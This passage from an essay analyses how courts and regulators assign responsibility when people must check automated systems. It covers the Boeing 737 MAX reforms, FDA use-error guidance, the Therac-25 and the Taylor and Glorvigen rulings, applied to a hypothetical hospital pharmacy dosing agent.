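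From preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose crew also faced a confusing series of messages. The NTSB did not say that the pilots had performed well, and it acknowledged that training, operation and earlier experience also affect how people respond. It noted that experts generally agree that aircraft should be designed so that any human error has limited consequences.

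### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted aircraft manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

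Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section bars the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the maker has "accounted for realistic assumptions regarding the time for pilot responses". The maker must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or another form of technical validation, and take account of what experts in human performance generally accept. However, according to the text reprinted by GAMA, the ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from an expert review.

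Congress had reason to single out response time. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the MAX and found that makers seemed to assume pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. According to GAMA, the figure came from guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a failure and one to three more to react. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. The panel found no studies that supported the official times. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had recorded substantially longer times, even for events they expected, and some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes. The manufacturers' working group accepted the criticism and recommended that makers validate response times with representative pilots, in realistic conditions that include surprise.

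The Act also requires makers to use airline pilots of varying experience when they evaluate a new aircraft type. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA now includes such pilots, from American and foreign airlines, in the evaluations that help determine training. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which is voluntary industry guidance for testing cockpit designs, recommends three to five crews, including some pilots who have barely enough flying hours to qualify for the aircraft. It excludes test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios, and it advises against training that dwells on one alert, because the crews might then guess which failure is coming.

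These precautions make a test more realistic, but five crews are too few to measure how often pilots respond correctly. If 40% of all crews would mishandle a failure, five crews chosen at random would still all handle it correctly about 8% of the time, and three crews about 22%. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of crews respond correctly, a manufacturer would need 59 successes in a row. Small tests are good for discovering that a display confuses people, which is mainly what section 25.1302 covers, but they cannot support a precise figure in a safety assessment.

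Other reforms deal with assumptions that change or that nobody outside the manufacturer sees. In *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, the FAA asks manufacturers to disclose any new information or design change that could undermine an assumption behind the approval, including assumptions about human performance. The notice does not have the force of law, and the FAA was still writing the binding rule. According to the FAA (2022), a committee that reviewed the certification process had also advised manufacturers to give airlines the assumptions behind their safety assessments and to check those assumptions against airlines' experience. It also suggested looking at errors of manual flying skill, which section 25.1302 leaves out.

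The FAA rewrote section 25.1309 in 2024. In the accompanying guidance, it responded to a 2014 NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. But the FAA does not list the seven recommendations from 2019 among those the new rule addresses.

Boeing admitted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash and settled nearly all of the families' claims, so the juries in the few cases that went to trial only had to set compensation. In November 2025 a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the estate of Shikha Garg, a United Nations environmental worker. With agreed interest, the payment came to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). In May 2026 another Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. The award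 included $21 million for what Stumo went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for the family's grief, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million*. The family also sought punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers. Those claims failed in the trial court, and the family's lawyers said they would appeal.

These verdicts show that a maker can have to pay for a disaster in which trained people were at the controls, but not how a jury would have divided the blame. Because of Boeing's admission, no jury had to weigh the company's assumptions against the conduct of the pilots or the airline. A jury did make that kind of comparison after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. A lawyer arguing over the invented hospital's $10 million could cite the MAX as evidence of what a careful developer should test, but not to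 support a particular percentage split of the blame.

### The assumed catch rate in the pharmacy

Suppose the developer in the pharmacy case had written a safety assessment, and had assumed in it that pharmacists would catch 95% of wrong orders. The number of wrong orders that get through in a shift is the number of orders, multiplied by the model's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that the pharmacist misses:

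600 × 1/200 × 0.05 = 0.15

That is about one wrong order every seven shifts. If pharmacists really catch only 60% of wrong orders, 1.2 get through per shift. Eight times as many patients are then exposed to a wrong order, even though the model is as accurate as the developer said.

The calculation can also start from a target and give the reliability the model needs, as it does in aircraft certification. To keep the figure at 0.15 per shift with pharmacists who catch 60%, the developer would need a model that is wrong once in 1,600 orders instead of once in 200. In this example, an inflated catch rate lets the developer sell a model that is wrong eight times as often as it should be.

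A catch rate of 60% is not especially pessimistic. The pharmacists tested by Lester and colleagues had a higher rate, but Anthropic's testers had a far lower one. At the testers' rate, 2.6 of the three wrong orders in a shift would get through on average.

How the developer tests the catch rate matters as much as how many pharmacists it recruits. If it plants wrong doses at random in otherwise accurate records, a pharmacist who compares each dose with the patient's weight and kidney results will catch many of them. In practice, the agent may propose a wrong dose because someone typed the wrong weight into the record. The pharmacist then checks the dose against the same wrong weight, and it looks fine. Boeing's simulator test had a similar gap, because in the crashes a single false reading both triggered MCAS and confused the pilots who had to diagnose the problem. A realistic test would plant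 the wrong weight and let the agent produce the wrong dose from it.

In aviation, the manufacturer has the first duty to test an assumption about pilots, because it relies on that assumption to justify its design. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that uses a catch rate to argue that its product is safe, so the developer had the first duty to test the 95% figure. It also has a financial interest in a high figure, which is a reason to demand evidence for it. The developer should test the figure with pharmacists who had no part in the design, and tell buyers how fast the pharmacists were working and what they could see on the screen.

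But the developer cannot measure how well pharmacists perform in a hospital it has never visited. The hospital chose the pace of one order a minute and can observe its own staff. The hospital also has more control over the design than an airline has over a cockpit, since it built the agent and decided what the pharmacist would see. It should therefore have repeated the test in its own pharmacy before using the agent, and again whenever it changed the pace or the model. It should also have reported the results to the developer, much as the committee on aircraft certification wanted airlines to do.

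Blame then depends on what each party did with the figure. If the developer reported a 95% catch rate and said it came from pharmacists who checked 20 orders an hour, a hospital that demanded 60 an hour had little excuse for relying on it. If the developer had not tested the figure, or did not disclose the test conditions, the hospital could fairly say it had been misled. If the developer sold a general-purpose model without any claim about pharmacists, only the hospital had made an assumption about them in this setting, so the hospital was mainly responsible for testing it.

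The test would have been easy to run. With 20 planted errors, a pharmacist who catches 95% would miss about one, while a pharmacist who catches 60% would miss about eight. That difference is too large to put down to luck, and a hospital could have found it within days.

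## Use error and foreseeable misuse in medical devices

Medical device makers can assume less about their users than aircraft makers, who can expect a trained pilot at the controls. A nurse may use several brands of pump in one week, and many patients operate devices at home with little training. Regulators therefore expect device makers to look for the mistakes people will make and, where possible, to design devices to prevent them.

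Regulators call such a mistake a "use error". The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines it as an act or omission that differs from what the maker expected and leads to a harmful or potentially harmful result that the user did not expect. Device failure can't be the only cause of that result. Approving the overdose in the invented pharmacy meets this definition. The pharmacist expected a safe dose, and the model's mistake was not the only cause because the order also needed the pharmacist's approval.

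Calling an incident "user error" presumes that the user was at fault, whereas "use error" leaves the cause to be investigated, and the cause is often the design. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standard on device usability, makes this point in *Medical devices* (2020). Older FDA guidance, excerpted in *Identifying and Understanding Medical Device Use Errors*, went further and attributed users' difficulties "usually" to a poorly designed system.

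Researchers found some support for this view when they classified 150 device faults reported by American and British regulators. According to *Medical Devices*, over 70% arose in design and less than 5% came mainly from faulty use. But regulators had already identified these problems as device faults, so the sample probably leaves out many mistakes made at the bedside.

### Error, misuse and abnormal use

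The standard IEC 62366-1 covers a device's user interface, including its screens, controls, alarms and labels. A companion standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 14971, covers risk management as a whole. The two standards classify mistakes differently, and the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, gives examples that help distinguish the categories.

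A person who enters a laboratory value in millimoles per litre when the device expects milligrams per decilitre makes a use error. For blood glucose, the two numbers differ by a factor of 18. The IEC counts the error as part of normal use because the person was trying to use the device properly.

A patient who shares a single-use lancet with relatives, despite the instructions, commits foreseeable misuse. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines such misuse as use that the maker did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It can be deliberate or accidental, and professionals can commit it too.

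The IEC applies the term "abnormal use" only to deliberate violations of normal use that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. An example is a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's safety alarms because they keep going off.

Use of a device can be both abnormal and foreseeable. ISO (2020) gives the example of a single-use device whose users understand the warning against reuse but ignore it. No change to the interface would stop them, so this is abnormal use under the IEC standard. But the maker can predict it, so ISO 14971 still requires the maker to assess the risk and perhaps control it without relying on the interface.

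Suppose the pharmacist in the invented hospital approved the overdose without looking at it. The developer might call this abnormal use, since the IEC's examples include deliberate disregard of safety information. That argument is weak if a better interface could have prevented the lapse, for instance by keeping the approval button inactive until the pharmacist had opened the patient's kidney results. The lapse is also predictable, because people often approve what software shows them. In August 2026 the FDA adopted a definition of abnormal use close to the IEC's, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy.

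### Design first, instructions last

The FDA asks device makers to identify the hazards of using a device, reduce them, and then test the finished design. Makers identify hazards by studying known problems with similar devices, breaking the work into tasks, watching people at work and letting them try prototypes. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, so checking a drug order would qualify.

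Aircraft makers assess a failure by both its severity and its probability. The FDA tells device makers to concentrate on severity when deciding which use errors to address, because probability is very hard to determine and many errors emerge only when people try the device. The IEC also knows of no validated technique for predicting how likely a use error is. A device maker therefore has less room than Boeing had to justify a dangerous design by assuming that users will respond correctly.

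Once makers have found a hazard, both standards and the FDA guidance rank the ways to control it:

1. Safe design removes the opportunity for error or makes it less likely. For example, a connector may fit only the correct part.
2. Protective measures stop an error from causing harm or alert the user to it. An interlock, for instance, prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state.
3. Information and training tell users about the hazard and how to avoid it.

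Under IEC 62366-1, manufacturers must follow this order of priority. The FDA ranks information and training last because users have to remember what they learned or look it up, and they may forget it over time or not have the label at hand.

In the pharmacy, safe design could mean that the agent cannot propose a dose above the maximum for a patient's kidney function. A protective measure could be a lock that requires a second pharmacist's approval for the most dangerous drugs. An instruction in the manual for pharmacists to check every order is only information. The pharmacist's approval is not part of the software, and it has the same weakness as an instruction because it depends on a person's attention and memory.

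The FDA's examples of safe design include automating tasks that people tend to get wrong. That makes sense for a pump that calculates its own flow rate, but an agent that drafts drug orders gives the pharmacist the new task of checking them, which people also do badly.

In the final test, people representative of the real users perform every critical task with the finished device in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group and generally excludes the maker's employees. Participants may consult the instructions, but testers must not tell them to. The maker investigates the cause of any error that could do serious harm, and any such error that occurs should be one that a better design could not remove.

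Like the small tests with airline crews, a test of this size can't establish a low error rate. If one user in a hundred makes a particular mistake, a test with 15 participants has only a 14% chance of revealing it. For the pharmacy agent, the test conditions would matter as much as the number of participants. A half-hour test in which 15 pharmacists see a wrong order on every fifth screen would meet the recommended minimum, but it would reveal little about how well pharmacists catch errors in the ninth hour of a shift in which one order in 200 is wrong.

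### What makers must send to the FDA

The FDA's latest final guidance on this evidence is *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026). The agency issued it on 29 May and began applying it on 1 August. The guidance divides applications into three categories. In Category 1, the maker submits only a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, the maker explains why it doesn't need to submit a new user test. In Category 3, the maker submits a full report with test results.

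FDA staff gave examples of these categories at a briefing in July. A new lancet whose blade retracts permanently after one use falls into Category 2, because it is simple and resembles devices already on the market. The retracting blade also prevents the sharing described earlier. An implanted infusion pump whose maker replaces the programming screen with a colour touchscreen falls into Category 3, partly because such pumps have a history of use errors.

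In another example, a maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface alone. FDA staff put this change in Category 1 because they reasoned that it does not affect the users, the interface or the use. This example is more troubling for AI because people find rarer errors harder to catch. A maker could therefore weaken the human check by improving the software, without having to submit a new user test.

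The final guidance is more lenient than the 2022 draft, which required a full report for any new device with a critical task. Makers can now argue that a device is simple enough, or its safeguards well enough proven, not to need one. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, Lenz (2026) expects FDA reviewers to ask for test results anyway. The FDA also recommends that makers keep their human factors records even when they don't submit them, and an injured patient's lawyer would want to see those records too.

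The FDA revised its main 2016 human factors guidance on 3 August 2026. The revision updated definitions but left the core expectations unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

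The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to prevent this, but the manufacturer, AECL, relied mainly on software in the Therac-25.

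In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already received an enormous overdose, and now received another. Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

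The operator had mistyped the prescription and continued after an error message, but the overdose also depended on a software fault. AECL at first denied that the machine could have caused an overdose. Its engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested that the first patient had received an electric shock. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the malfunction and found that it depended on typing speed. If the operator corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the machine fired a beam at X-ray strength with no target in place.

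The operator's typing slip was a factual cause of both accidents, but typing mistakes are common, and she had corrected hers. The Therac-20 contained the same software fault, but its hardware safeguards prevented harm. The Therac-25's error message did not tell the operator that the dose might have been dangerously high, and she could continue with a single keystroke. AECL had also made optimistic assumptions in its 1983 safety analysis, which left out residual software errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion.

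AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape over the switch. The FDA found the notice inadequate because it did not properly explain the defect or the danger. In January 1987, before AECL had installed hardware safeguards, an unrelated software fault, which disabling the key did not address, caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. An independent device that shut off the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong position could have protected patients from both faults. AECL eventually added such hardware protection.

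### When clinical software is not a device

A developer can avoid the FDA's device rules altogether if its software does not legally count as a device. In 2016 Congress created an exemption for some software that gives advice to health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
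- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition makes the clinician a partial substitute for the regulator. Congress in effect assumed that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation will be able to judge it. But the experiments on automation bias show that people who can review a recommendation don't always do so.

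The FDA had considered this problem in its 2022 guidance, which warned that clinicians were more likely to over-rely on software that gave a single answer or that they had to act on urgently. The guidance therefore treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that such conditions had no clear basis in the statute. The law firm Frier Levitt reports a practical complaint that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines supported only one treatment.

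The FDA relaxed this rule on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new position "a bit confusing" because a specific treatment output still formally fails the third condition. The decision not to enforce the rules is neither an approval of the software nor a finding that it is safe.

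Urgency still affects whether software counts as a device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can qualify for this leniency, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA has therefore loosened one of the two limits it had linked to automation bias and kept at least part of the other. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. The loosened limit was a poor defence against over-reliance anyway, since a hurried pharmacist can accept the first of three options as uncritically as a single option.

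The hypothetical pharmacy agent meets the first condition if it reads ordinary records, such as weight, allergies and individual laboratory results. If it also interpreted continuous readings from a glucose monitor, it would be a device. The second condition is harder to meet. The FDA expects medical information to come from verifiable sources, and treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. A dose that a general-purpose model produces from its training data could fail for the same reason, so calculating the dose from a cited guideline would be legally safer.

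The closest precedent for the third condition is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements for such software if no other option is appropriate. But the pharmacy agent always proposes one complete order, even when several drugs or doses would be reasonable, and the new policy does not cover it in those cases.

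The fourth condition is the agent's biggest problem. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the FDA is more likely to treat software as a device the more of a "black box" it is to clinicians. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing the kidney result and the dosing rule beside each order, but the pharmacist would still have only one minute. Because the condition concerns what the software is intended to do, a developer might satisfy it with a well-designed screen. A regulator that looked only at the screen would miss the main danger, which is that the hospital's pace could make independent review impossible.

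If the agent is a device, someone has to be responsible for it as its manufacturer. Under ISO 14971, a company should count as the manufacturer if it modifies a device or changes its intended use, and makes it available under its own name. That would make the hospital that built the agent a stronger candidate than the developer of the general-purpose model. It is less clear whether a hospital that uses the agent only on its own wards is making it available.

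### What approval buys the maker

Regulation can also protect a maker from lawsuits. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a state may not impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Under US Supreme Court decisions, whether a patient's lawsuit amounts to such a requirement depends largely on how the device reached the market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, finding it substantially equivalent to an older device but not requiring any particular design. The Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed.

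*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with full premarket approval. Charles Riegel's doctor used it in a heavily calcified artery, which the label advised against, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law barred the family's claims over the catheter's design and labelling. The FDA had approved this specific device, and Medtronic could not change its design or label in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each premarket approval application, compared with about 20 on a 510(k) submission.

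Patients can still sue the maker if it broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty, for example if it departed from the approved design. Pre-emption also generally leaves malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals in place. In a case like Riegel's, a jury might have considered whether the maker should have designed a stronger balloon, knowing that doctors would sometimes exceed the limit. Pre-emption prevents the jury from considering this, so a claim over the doctor's conduct is more promising.

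Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, made the case for the shield: the FDA considers everyone a device might help or harm, while a jury sees one injured person. This argument also applies to use errors. In a 2022 draft of its human factors guidance, the FDA acknowledged that eliminating every use-related risk may be neither necessary nor practical. If the agency has knowingly accepted a small risk for a large benefit, a jury that makes the company pay for it may discourage useful devices. Juries could also make incompatible demands of the same design.

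Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device had injured many women. She doubted that Congress meant to take away patients' right to sue. She also noted that a maker without complete immunity could still cite FDA approval in its defence. Another objection is that the FDA decides before a device is in wide use, relying largely on the maker's own evidence. Lawsuits can reveal what happened later, and the prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to keep looking for problems.

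Ginsburg's argument is stronger when safety depends on a human check. A test with 15 users cannot show how often thousands of pharmacists will miss an error, so approval based on it provides little information about that risk. The case for deferring to the FDA would be stronger if the agency had also examined evidence of how often pharmacists miss errors when working at a specified pace, and had limited the approval to that pace.

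The invented agent's route to market could therefore determine whom the patient can still sue. If the software is exempt from the device rules, or the FDA chooses not to enforce them, the developer has no device approval to block a state claim. Ordinary 510(k) clearance would give it little more protection. If the agent had full premarket approval, the patient would probably lose any claim that its approved design was unsafe, and the hospital could face most of the $10 million claim even if a safer design would have prevented the overdose.

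## Warnings, instructions and training

If no federal approval blocks the patient's claim, the developer will probably argue that it told the hospital a person had to check every order. The strength of that defence depends on three duties that people often confuse. Warning users means telling them about a danger, such as the model sometimes misplacing the decimal point in a dose. Instructing them means explaining how to use the product safely, such as by comparing each dose with the patient's latest kidney result. Training them means having them practise until they can do this reliably in the conditions they will work in.

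A maker can write warnings and instructions once and send them to every buyer. Minnesota's courts treat them as two parts of a single duty to warn, which a supplier owes to every user it can reasonably foresee. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2012), an adequate warning attracts the attention of those the product could harm, explains how the injury happens, and gives instructions for using the product safely. Training costs more because each person has to learn the skill separately. The employer is usually responsible for it, as part of its duty to supervise its staff.

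### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that makes drugs or medical devices can often meet its duty to warn patients by giving an adequate warning to their doctor. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court repeated its reasons for the doctrine from a 1978 case about a contraceptive device. Patients can get such products only through a doctor, who has a duty to learn about the products and to combine that knowledge with what they know about the patient. Patients also rely mainly on the doctor's judgment, and the doctor decides what to tell them.

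A patient whose doctor ignored a good warning may therefore have a claim against the doctor but usually has none against the maker for failing to warn. In 1989 the same court used the doctrine to hold that pharmacists need not warn patients about prescription drugs, because the prescribing doctor already has that duty. The ruling did not cover a pharmacist's duty to notice a wrong dose.

### A surgeon's third robotic operation

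In September 2008 the urologist Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci, a robot that lets surgeons operate remotely through small incisions. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised operation with the robot.

The robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, required two supervised operations. Harrison Medical Center, which had bought the robot, required no more than that before letting a surgeon use it alone. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four, and under either rule Bildsten would have had a supervisor for Taylor's operation. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the da Vinci only after 150 to 250 procedures. The FDA had not approved the training programme, according to the Washington Court of Appeals' *Taylor v. Intuitive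 Surgical* (2015).

Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It told them not to use the robot for prostate surgery on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or on patients who had previously had lower abdominal surgery. It also warned that operating without tilting the patient steeply head-down was unsafe. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three such abdominal operations. Because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Taylor suffered a torn rectal wall, then respiratory and kidney failure, and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later.

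Taylor had sued, and his widow, Josette, continued the case. The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. She sought $8.45 million from the company, according to Design World's *Court says da Vinci manufacturer is obligated to warn hospitals about risks*. The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn, and the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. That finding is unsurprising, since Bildsten had gone against the company's advice on three points. But the judge had declined to tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. In 2017 the state supreme court threw out the verdict for that reason and ordered a new trial.

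### Why the hospital needed its own warning

The court relied partly on the wording of Washington's product liability statute, which requires makers to provide adequate warnings "with the product". Because the hospital had bought the robot, the court concluded that it was entitled to the warnings. The court also reasoned that a hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and how much practice they need first, and cannot set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. It compared the hospital to an airline, noting that an aircraft maker does not supply its manual only to pilots, because "the airline owner needs a copy as well". The learned intermediary doctrine did not help Intuitive, because doctors pass warnings on to patients and have no such role towards hospitals.

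The practical reason is more persuasive, because the surgeon and the hospital make different decisions. The surgeon chooses the patient and needs to know that a body mass index of 39 is too high. The hospital decides when a surgeon may work alone, and the most useful fact at the trial for that decision was the experts' figure of 150 to 250 procedures. Even a clear warning about obese patients would not have helped the hospital decide how many supervised operations to require.

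Intuitive, the robot's maker, said it had given the hospital the user manual, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *You Be the Judge* (2019). The family's lawyer told the Associated Press that the manual left out "the real dangers". The family also alleged that Intuitive kept its training requirements light because a hospital of this size would not buy a $1.8 million robot that required long and costly training. *Hospital settles lawsuit after credentialing surgeon on robot* reports that the hospital's robotics committee included Intuitive's consultants, and that the hospital based its requirements solely on the company's training programme. If so, the hospital had plenty of contact with Intuitive, but got its advice on training from a company with an interest in the sale.

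Lawyers who write about device litigation criticised the ruling. Yeary (2017) called it "bizarre" and said that the court cited no precedent for a separate duty to warn hospitals because none existed. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) described it as an unwarranted expansion of the law. The court acknowledged that the question was new. The state's hospital association also sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may have opposed the rule, even though it would give them more information, because a hospital that has received a warning is easier to blame for ignoring it.

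The court made a second change that favoured patients. The jury in the first trial had considered whether Intuitive was negligent, but the supreme court held that strict liability applied, so the question would be whether the warnings were adequate, however careful Intuitive had been. Intuitive had relied on an exception in the 1965 Restatement for products that nobody can make safe but that are still worth having, such as the rabies vaccine, which can have serious side effects but prevents a fatal disease. The court pointed out that this exception covers only products with proper warnings, so a maker cannot use it to get a more lenient test of its warnings. Washington is thus stricter about warnings than the American Law Institute's later Restatement.

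Three of the nine justices dissented. They agreed that strict liability applied and that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but they argued that only the hospital could sue over this duty because it was owed to the hospital. Justice Madsen, who wrote the dissent, added that Josette Taylor had already settled with the hospital over its decision to let Bildsten operate. On this view, a maker that left a hospital uninformed would never be liable for that failure to the patients whom the information would have protected. The Washington Supreme Court narrowly avoided that result, with five justices supporting the majority's reasoning and a sixth agreeing only with the outcome.

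It is unclear whether a second jury ever heard the case. Intuitive Surgical (2018) described its pending product liability lawsuits in a quarterly filing for the period to June 2018 without naming Taylor's. Some alleged that the company had failed to provide adequate training resources. A new jury would have had to decide what a hospital needs to know beyond the manual, and whether knowing it would have changed the hospital's rules.

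### The flight lesson missing from the record

*Glorvigen v. Cirrus* concerned training more directly. In December 2002 Gary Prokop, a private pilot in Minnesota with at least 200 hours in an older Cessna, bought a Cirrus SR22. The SR22 was about a third faster and, unlike the Cessna, had an autopilot. Prokop was licensed to fly only when he could see the ground. A pilot who strays into cloud can lose all sense of whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or turning, and this is a leading cause of small-plane crashes. In the SR22, the correct response is to switch on the autopilot.

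Cirrus included two days of training in the purchase price and hired a flight school, the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation, to provide it. In Flight Lesson 4a, the pilot wears a hood that blocks the view outside, switches on the autopilot and turns the aircraft around, as if to leave the cloud. Prokop's instructor testified that he had given the lesson and forgotten to record it, but neither the training record nor Prokop's logbooks confirmed this. Prokop had received the same information in handbooks, diagrams and a slide presentation.

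Before dawn on 18 January 2003, Prokop took off with a friend, James Kosak, to watch their sons play hockey. He hit turbulence, flew into conditions where he could not see the horizon, and lost control. Both men died. An accident investigator testified that Prokop never switched on the autopilot. The investigator blamed Prokop's decision to fly, but also said that nobody had given him the tools to make a better decision or to recover.

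Both families sued Cirrus. In 2009 a jury found Cirrus 37.5% at fault, the flight school 37.5% and Prokop 25%. It set damages at $7.4 million for Kosak's family and $12 million for Prokop's. MPR News' *Cirrus not required to train pilot* (2012) reports an award of more than $16 million. That figure fits if the Prokop family's damages were reduced by a quarter for his share of the fault, which would leave a total of $16.4 million.

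The families never received the money because an appeals court overturned the verdict, and in 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that decision by four votes to two. The majority held that the duty to warn requires accurate and thorough instructions but not training. Nobody had argued that Cirrus's written instructions were inaccurate or incomplete, only that they could not replace the lesson. Cirrus had promised the lesson in a contract, and the majority held that breaking that promise supports only a claim for breach of contract. Such claims generally provide poor compensation for a death. Kosak had no contract with Cirrus, so his family could not easily bring even that claim.

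The two dissenting justices thought the majority had decided a question that belonged to the jury. Everyone agreed that Cirrus had a duty to warn, and in Minnesota a jury decides whether a warning is adequate. This jury had heard the flight school's own director of transition training testify that classroom teaching of the manoeuvre was not enough and pilots had to practise it in the air. Cirrus and its supporters had argued that a ruling for the families would force even coffee-pot makers to train their customers. The dissenting justices called the comparison absurd, because the care a supplier must take depends on how dangerous the product is.

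The dissent also argued that someone who agrees to provide a service necessary for another person's safety must do so with reasonable care, even if the agreement is a contract. Otherwise, it pointed out, patients could not sue their doctors for malpractice. This is a better basis for liability than a general duty to train, because it would apply only to makers that had promised training. Product Law Perspective's *Are Aircraft Sellers Liable in Tort for Failure to Train* (2013) reports that courts in many states allow such claims for injury or death. It also says that the other half of the Minnesota ruling, that the duty to warn does not include training, is consistent with current law.

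The lesson might not have saved Prokop, and the court did not decide whether it would have. He had read or seen several explanations of what to do and still did not do it, perhaps because he had never practised it under pressure.

### What the two rulings require together

Together, the rulings suggest that a maker must inform the organisation that uses its product but need not train that organisation's people to use it competently. Courts elsewhere need not follow either ruling. An important difference between the cases is that Prokop owned the aircraft and flew it himself, so there was no hospital or airline between him and the maker to provide the missing training. The Washington court did not rule on a duty to train, because Taylor's widow had argued for one in the trial court but dropped the point on appeal.

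A maker may nevertheless have to disclose how much training its product requires. The hospital could not have set a sensible rule for the da Vinci without knowing how long surgeons take to master it. Prokop's family could have made the same argument. If pilots cannot learn the autopilot manoeuvre from a book, a handbook that omits this fact is arguably incomplete.

### A developer that knows nobody can follow its instruction

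Suppose the developer's terms state that "a qualified human must review all outputs", a common type of clause in the industry. The developer knows from its usage records that a single pharmacist at the hypothetical hospital approves 600 orders in ten hours. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 30 hours. The hospital could comply only by assigning three pharmacists or cutting the orders to 200.

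The clause is a poor warning by Minnesota's test. It gives an instruction but does not explain how or how often the model goes wrong, or why a reviewer might miss the error. An instruction also does little to guide safe use if the developer knows the customer is not following it. Cirrus was in a stronger position because Prokop could have followed its written instructions by pressing a button.

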